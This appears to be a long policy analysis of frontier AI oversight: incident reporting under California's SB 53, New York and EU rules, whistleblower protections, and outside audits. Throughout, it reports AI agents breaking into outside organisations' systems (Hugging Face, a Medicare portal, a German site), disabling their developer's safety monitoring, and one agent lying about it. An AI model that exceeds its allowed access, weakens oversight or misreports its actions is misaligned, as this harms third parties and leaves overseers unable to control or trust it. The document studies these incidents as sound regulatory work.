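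He also reached it early. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned him about the thresholds, she mentioned deaths, injuries and the $1 billion in damage, but neither of them brought up deception. The outside investigators published their findings about the logs more than two weeks later. Cal OES doesn't seem to have changed its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't answer the question about deception.

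### The same attack under New York and EU rules

New York's law was not in force in July, but even if it had been, the result would have been the same because it lists the same incidents. Its shorter deadline would have mattered only if the definition of an incident had covered the earlier warning signs.

Suppose it had, and OpenAI's duty to report began on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the internal server. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after they had finished. The shorter deadline would have given officials a chance to ask why OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests, although neither state's law lets them order a company to stop.

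The EU code fits the attack best. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it expressly includes cyberattacks. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity breaches, so a regulator would have to show that the attack seriously harmed property or broke a law that protects fundamental rights, perhaps because the agents copied private data.

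The EU has the most suitable definition and deadlines for incident reporting. But whether the Act covers models in testing is disputed, so a company can argue that neither applies to the laboratory accidents that have caused most concern.

### Whether the definition should be wider

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested.

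At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan similarly said that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about serious cyberattacks that did less than $1 billion in damage. She also thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce. Snow accepted that the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies disclosed them voluntarily, not because the law required it.

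Defenders of a narrow definition usually argue that a wider one would overwhelm a small office. Cal OES asked for two posts to run its SB 53 reporting channels, while John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that outside specialists were helping the company go through "billions of agent actions". If SB 53 made developers report every attempt by an agent to get round a restriction, two officials could easily miss an important report.

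This is a good argument against a very wide definition, but a moderately wider one would produce far fewer reports. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. A rule that covered only unauthorised access to someone else's systems would have produced at most three reports from those logs. Even if five developers each reported 20 cases a year, Cal OES would receive about two a week.

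A more troubling objection is that a wider duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer must report only what it discovers, so a company that wants to avoid reporting has a reason not to search old logs. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review their test logs regularly and by treating prompt reports leniently. They could also set heavier penalties for incidents that a company should have found but someone else discovered.

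Any new definition would also have to settle which models it covers, since less capable agents can also get into badly protected systems. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the company's incidents involved a "non frontier" model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower.

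### Incidents that developers find late or misunderstand

A better definition won't help if the developer doesn't know anything happened. Anthropic looked for intrusions like OpenAI's only after OpenAI had described the one involving Hugging Face, and it might never have checked otherwise. Guru explained that Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access during the tests, but a partner running them had mistakenly left a connection open. The organisations Claude got into had names very similar to those of the tests' fictional targets.

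News of an incident can take months to reach the people affected. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

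Those dates don't show where the process failed. OpenAI might have noticed the breach late, or noticed it quickly and taken weeks to decide whom to tell. Only the second would break a deadline that runs from discovery, and a regulator would need OpenAI's internal messages to tell which happened. California's SB 53 wouldn't have helped Australia much in either case, because it has developers send ordinary incident reports to Cal OES and doesn't require them to tell the victim.

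The dates of discovery are also a problem in the Hugging Face case. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says that the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which an official would need to know to enforce a deadline.

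OpenAI has since published more of its own cases, and by 16 October it had described 19 incidents of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. The list is valuable, and publishing it suggests that OpenAI isn't trying to hide its problems. But OpenAI chose which cases to include, and outsiders sometimes find others first. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website.

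Some incidents are hard to report accurately, even for a company that finds them quickly. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

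Of the events that have become public, these two come closest to SB 53's provision on deception. The agents interfered with their developer's monitoring, and one of them lied about it. But it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report either event. The known lie came after the agent had weakened the monitoring, so the agent may not have weakened it through deception. And if OpenAI can't tell whether the cause was harmless over-persistence or something worse, it can't easily judge whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

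An honest company could decide in good faith that a model's interference with monitoring doesn't qualify as a reportable incident, and be wrong. It could also file an incomplete report, because an agent that weakens monitoring may destroy the records of what it did next or prevent them from being made. Regulators should probably require a report whenever a model interferes with monitoring outside a test of that behaviour, and assess the danger later, because the interference is much easier to recognise than its effect on catastrophic risk.

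### What happens to a report that arrives

Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from members of the public, who can use the same portal, according to its website. Hugging Face could have filed a public report in July, but it would have had to describe an attack by an unknown model.

SB 53 doesn't say what the review should involve. Before Cal OES passes a report to another agency, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets and security. New York gives its AI office a clearer instruction, which is that it must consider sending incident reports to the state's Attorney General. Neither office has an express power to make the developer preserve its logs or pause its tests, so an official who reads an urgent report has to persuade the company or find another authority quickly.

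In August, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Snow told legislators that his staff were still writing procedures for responding to serious AI incidents and had begun briefing developers on their reporting duties. The Hugging Face attack, which seems to have prompted some of this work, was the state's first big case, and fortunately it did limited damage. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and argue that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

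Sorting reports will matter more if their number grows. An official who reads that agents "used an internal server in an unexpected way" has to recognise that this could be the start of an escape. OpenAI's responders knew the system far better than anyone at Cal OES could, yet they saw the agents' message board in June and let the test continue.

### Why a low count can't show that models are safe

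Nobody outside Cal OES seems to know how many incident reports it has received. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had come through the portal, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number. New York's reporting duty hasn't begun, and no count for the EU appears to be public.

If Cal OES is right about the threshold, companies could legally have left the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three intrusions unreported. California's first report could therefore show no incidents for a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers. Developers may still present a count of zero, one or two as evidence that the law is working and their models are safe.

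Comparing companies by their incident counts could be even more misleading. Suppose one developer checks every test log and reports six incidents, while a rival checks one log in a hundred and reports none. The rival may look safer only because it missed its incidents. If it also had six, each in a different log, and chose which logs to check at random, it would have about a 94% chance of finding none.

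A regulator could learn more by asking how many tests a company ran, what share of the logs it reviewed, how long each incident took to discover, and whether the company's own staff or someone else discovered it. Anthropic's three cases are informative mainly because the company also said how many logs it had searched. California doesn't ask for any of this information in an incident report. New York's AI office could require it by regulation before the office's first annual report in 2028.

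## Whistleblower protection in place of direct inspection

If a developer hides an incident, a regulator may still hear about it from someone who works there. California, New York and the EU protect some of the people who come forward. This protection matters most in California, because SB 53 gives nobody a right to inspect a model, so regulators depend on insiders for much of what a company doesn't report.

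### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Labor Code text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

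It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Security staff have a decent claim to coverage, because the whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property, while the incident reporting chapter requires death or injury.

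Other employees can rely on an older section of the Labor Code, which protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. A marketing manager who learns that her company lied about following its safety framework is protected if she reports it, because the lie violates SB 53. But neither provision protects her if she reports a danger that the company can legally create.

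An employee who discovers model B, the powerful in-house model that its developer left out of its published account, may have no breach to report if the company never promised to assess models like B. A colleague on the safety team could still report B as a danger, but only with reason to think it met SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will discourage reporting because the risks are new and hard to calculate.

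SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts included them, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluation groups.

### Where employees can report, and what happens if the company retaliates

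A covered employee can report to the Attorney General (who runs a hotline), a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, private research groups or the public. It also doesn't include Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports. However, any employee can report a breach of the law to Cal OES under the older section.

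Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could help bad news reach leadership even if a middle manager would prefer to hide it. However, the law doesn't stop a company from trying to work out who wrote a report. If only four engineers know about a model, the company can narrow the author of a report about it to those four.

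An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

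Lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers can seek damages under California's AI law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees can, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. The law's new section doesn't mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, and California courts have long let employees sue when a dismissal violates public policy. Greenberg Traurig is therefore probably right that employees can seek damages, though the first to try may face a long legal dispute over whether they are available.

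The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty applies to false statements, unreported incidents and similar breaches, but not retaliation.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the danger threatens only one person. New York workers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois's general whistleblower act has also protected good-faith reports of such dangers since 2025.

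The federal law that protects whistleblowers who report substantial and specific dangers covers only government employees, while protections for private-sector workers are mostly tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues tried to fill this gap in May 2025 with the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of getting a vote. The Act would protect current and former employees and contractors, and let them report to Congress as well as to regulators. It offers reinstatement and double back pay. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass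 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury after 180 days.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the bill protects reports of breaches of federal law but not of state AI laws, so it wouldn't necessarily help someone who reported a breach of SB 53. It also protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could answer a retaliation claim by pointing to almost anything it had done about the problem.

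### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be slow to implement its extension to the AI Act. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the public interest is in imminent danger.

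The AI Office takes reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. They can attach documents and answer officials' questions anonymously, which could help a lot because a first message often leaves out details an investigator needs. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

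The main weakness is geographical. According to AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI company staff, the directive protects only people with a contract under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but the directive won't protect her if her employer fires her for it. California law may not protect her either, because SB 53 doesn't protect reports to the AI Office and the older section covers breaches of American law, not of the AI Act.

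| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety incident risk | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | Breaches of the law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
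| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | Public bodies and managers |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill (not law) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, managers |

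### Whether someone inside knows

Supporters of whistleblower laws argue that employees see problems first. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups said that insiders "rather than regulators" have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build. Insiders can replace inspectors only if someone inside knows about the problem, recognises it as a breach or a serious danger, and is willing to speak, and if the regulator can act on what that person says.

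Research on corporate fraud gives the first premise some support. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases. Auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, exposed 7%, although both were supposed to look for fraud. But people other than employees, including journalists and industry regulators, exposed 83% of the cases, so the study is poor evidence for relying on employees alone.

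Insiders are also more likely to know about fraud, because somebody has to commit it. An AI system can cause a serious incident without anyone at the company noticing. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, and Anthropic found its models' three intrusions only when it searched old logs. Even a strong whistleblower law would not have produced a tip about either case before the company knew.

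Insiders are much more useful for exposing decisions, such as skipping a promised test or leaving a model off a list. The engineers who use model B every day know that it exists, and any of them could tell the regulator that the list is incomplete. The regulator could not learn this from the published account, however carefully it checked.

But knowledge inside a company doesn't always get out. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers exposed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

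### Whether that person recognises a breach

A safety researcher has a harder time recognizing a violation than an accountant who finds a fake invoice, because she has to compare what she sees with a framework that may commit the developer only to an "acceptable" level of risk. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed with the company that the model didn't need the safeguards that the Midas Project said were missing. A researcher at OpenAI could easily have assumed that the group had settled the question.

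The knowledge needed to spot a breach may also be spread across several people. The engineer who uses model B may never see the risk summaries that the company sends to Cal OES, which are secret. If a summary falsely stated that the company had no untested internal models, she wouldn't know, and the lawyer who wrote it might never have heard of B.

Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to show each summary to the staff whose work it describes. Employees could then correct the summary before it went to the state, which would also help companies that had made an honest mistake. A company could still limit the most sensitive details to those who already know them.

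SB 53 already gives companies a small incentive to share information with their staff. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, an employee who doesn't know that her company has reported an incident may reasonably believe that it hasn't, and report it herself.

### What an employee stands to lose

Employees of AI companies have sometimes been willing to speak out. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

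People who report fraud often suffer for it. Dyck and his co-authors found that in 82% of cases where the employee's name became known, the employee said they had been forced out or had lost important responsibilities. Many employees presumably expect this.

Paying whistleblowers seems to help expose fraud. In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The SEC has a similar programme, which pays 10–30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million, and it has awarded more than $2 billion since 2011. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* reports that tips led to about 70% of the money the US recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The sum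 is large, but the firm represents whistleblowers, and its figure measures dollars rather than the share of frauds that tips uncovered.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward, and copying the SEC's percentages would pay too little in California. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. In the EU, 10% of the largest possible fine for a company of Alphabet's size would be about €900 million, which is probably more than a whistleblower would need to come forward.

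Equity also gives employees a reason to stay silent even if their employer would never retaliate. If a researcher owns $2 million in shares and her report leads to an investigation that cuts the company's value by 10%, she loses $200,000. Most staff at private AI companies can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so they can't easily sell before reporting a problem. Sayidali and colleagues recommend that Congress expressly treat taking back equity as retaliation. This would address deliberate punishment but not losses from a fall in the company's value.

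Confidentiality agreements are easier to fix. A US Government Accountability Office report found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC therefore treats using a silencing agreement as a violation in itself, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. California's SB 53 similarly bans companies from making, adopting or enforcing such contracts for covered employees, whereas the federal bill only prevents enforcement after someone has spoken. But California's $10,000 fine would have to be much larger for companies to take the ban seriously.

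Some researchers who lose their jobs could also lose the right to live in the United States. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to ban retaliation through a worker's immigration status.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and in posts on X that the stated reasons were a pretext.

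NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the employees' differing accounts of their firings. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, and said she couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

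OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard such information because an attacker could use it.

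The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the results of its investigation, and the researchers can't disprove accusations they say they never received in detail.

All three probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but talking to METR isn't a protected report because METR is a private non-profit. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. The older California law, New York's law and the federal bill wouldn't protect them either, because their lists of recipients don't include private evaluators. The EU directive protects public disclosures in limited cases, but a confidential conversation with METR isn't a public disclosure.

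The researchers would have a better case if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 before OpenAI fired them. They would then need to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, after which OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The lack of written reasons might help Korbak, while Wang's access to the executive's inbox might help OpenAI. The letter to the safety leadership can't support such a claim because the researchers sent it after they were fired.

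If Korbak had emailed evidence of a breach to the Attorney General, SB 53 would have protected him, but it would not have protected him if he had sent the same email to METR. This is awkward, because METR's staff are more likely than the Attorney General's to understand the evidence. Bullock still has a point about outside groups in general, because a law that protected disclosures to any organisation that said it was concerned with safety would make it hard for a company to keep legitimate secrets.

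A narrower rule would avoid most of that problem. It could protect an employee who gives information relevant to an evaluator's work to an evaluator the company has brought in. That would cover much of what Korbak says he was doing, but not reading an executive's email.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is true. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three feared the company's communications about them had chilled open disagreement on safety. The main contact for an outside investigation lost his job about a month after the investigators published their report, and employees who saw this may well tell future investigators less.

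### Public resignations

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

Coxon's resignation had a large effect on the public debate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how it went viral and Anthropic's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down. But an official trying to enforce SB 53 can't do much with a warning about extinction. She needs to know which promise a company broke, when, and who has the records.

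An employee who resigns loses access to the systems that hold the evidence, so someone who has found a specific breach should usually report it before resigning. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so it is uncertain how far it would protect someone who reports a breach after leaving. The federal bill would cover former employees.

In July, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried and willing to say so under their own names, but it doesn't show whether any of their employers has broken the law.

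### Whether the regulator can act on a tip

A tip helps California most if it describes a breach of SB 53, because the Attorney General can then subpoena particular records and sue. The law also encourages safety staff to report dangers that break no law, but the state may be unable to act on them. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

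The AI Office is better placed because it can follow up a tip about a systemic risk even if nobody has broken the law, provided the Act covers the model.

Tips shouldn't overwhelm either regulator. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 fiscal year and paid awards to 68 people, many of them for tips from earlier years. A body that oversees thousands of companies needs a large staff to find the few good leads. California has only a handful of frontier developers, so even a small team could read every report carefully.

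Understanding the reports will be harder. An employee might write that her team tested a model with too little computing time to bring out its full abilities, so the published result is too reassuring. A consumer protection lawyer can't judge that claim without technical help, and must also consider that the employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. The most useful tips therefore tell the regulator where to find evidence, for example by giving a model's name, the date engineers started using it and the server that holds its logs.

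### What silence proves

Suppose a regulator believes there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious breach. If an insider would have a 50% chance of reporting such a breach within a year, a year without a tip lowers the regulator's estimate to about 11%. If the chance of a report is only 10%, the estimate falls to just over 18%. The absence of tips is therefore almost no reassurance when insiders are unlikely to report, and a regulator can't easily tell how likely they are to do so.

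A company that punishes whistleblowers will produce fewer tips than one that thanks them, because its employees will be afraid to speak up. A regulator that only counts tips could therefore conclude that it is the safer developer.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that wrongdoing often goes unreported. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, even though large public companies have compulsory audits and a powerful regulator. The study looked at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. Those companies came under unusually close scrutiny afterwards, which let the researchers estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

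The California Legislature requires the state's Attorney General to send it and the governor an annual report, from 1 January 2027, with anonymised and combined details of tips from covered employees. A first report with no tips could mean that the companies are obeying the law, that their staff don't know about the hotline, or that their staff are afraid to call it. The Attorney General could survey covered employees anonymously to learn which is more likely, but somebody would still have to inspect the companies to find out whether they are obeying the law.

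## Outside auditors and evaluators as a supplement to regulators' staff

Regulators that can't hire enough experts can use outsiders' work. AI developers already let some outside groups test their models or read their internal reports, and from 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year. An outsider's finding is usually better evidence than a company's own report, but how much better depends on what the outsider checked and how much the company controlled the work.

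### What an outsider can check

A capability evaluation, such as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, measures what a model can do. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off, but needs to know almost nothing about the company.

An audit checks whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires. If a safety framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, the auditor looks for the contract, the dates and the results. Most of this requires no access to the model. A company with weak promises could pass its audit while selling a dangerous model.

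Reviewers of a risk argument judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. A reviewer asks how good the evidence for each claim is, and whether the conclusion would still hold if one of the claims were false.

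None of these is certain to uncover model B, the in-house model that its developer left out of its published account. An evaluator who receives only model A will not test B. An auditor with a right to see the computing records might find B there. The most promising format is probably the one that the non-profit evaluator METR tried in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, though all four companies took part voluntarily. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

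### Who chooses, who pays and who grants access

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. If the developer also pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. And if the developer decides what the evaluator may see, even an honest evaluator can reach a reassuring conclusion because it never saw the worrying evidence.

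In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, which means they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

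Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on one evaluation contract. Its wider relationship with Anthropic is more of a concern. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Anthropic's model, Claude. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

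METR relies on donations, which makes it less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs developers to give it access. Evaluators may also want to work for these companies one day. Since working on the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how small the field is.

### What Illinois will require

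New York's original RAISE Act bill, which predated the Illinois law, required an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but legislators removed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that New York doesn't require independent audits. A New York developer only has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result.

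The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. The act doesn't say whether "materials" includes the model itself or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wanted to test a safeguard might have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

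The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and explain the auditor's methods. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. This assessment could establish facts that no published document can, such as whether the head of safety can stop a launch.

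The audit requirement has some large gaps. It covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would assess how a company handles incidents mainly against the promises in its framework. The framework duty also starts on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors may have little past conduct to examine.

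The state may also be unable to see the full results. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. If the auditor found that a developer had skipped a promised test, and the developer redacted the details as a trade secret, officials would see that details had been removed and a general reason for the removal. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

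A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### The EU code and the argument over licences

A company that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the capabilities of its systemic-risk models, in addition to its own testing. It must send the AI Office the evaluators' available reports or explain why it used no outside evaluator.

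The code lets a company skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a company that offered poor terms could probably use this second exception without breaking any rule, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms.

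US federal law does not yet require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Anthropic says that it and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. DLA Piper says audits are under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". In October 2026 Politico published another draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

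The best argument for licensing auditors is that the government could revoke a licence, and an auditor who risks losing every client has more reason to be careful than one who risks losing a single contract. But slow or expensive licensing could exclude small non-profits and leave the work to large consultancies, and a government that disliked an evaluator's findings could refuse to license it. Stanciuc reports that no standards for this work exist yet, so a licensing body would first have to write them. A public register, with disclosure of conflicts of interest and a power to remove auditors for bad work, would give most of the benefit with less risk of excluding evaluators.

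### METR's October review of Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

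METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low matters more to a regulator than the agreement itself. If good safeguards kept the risk low, the next model might be safe too, but if the models simply weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the finding becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

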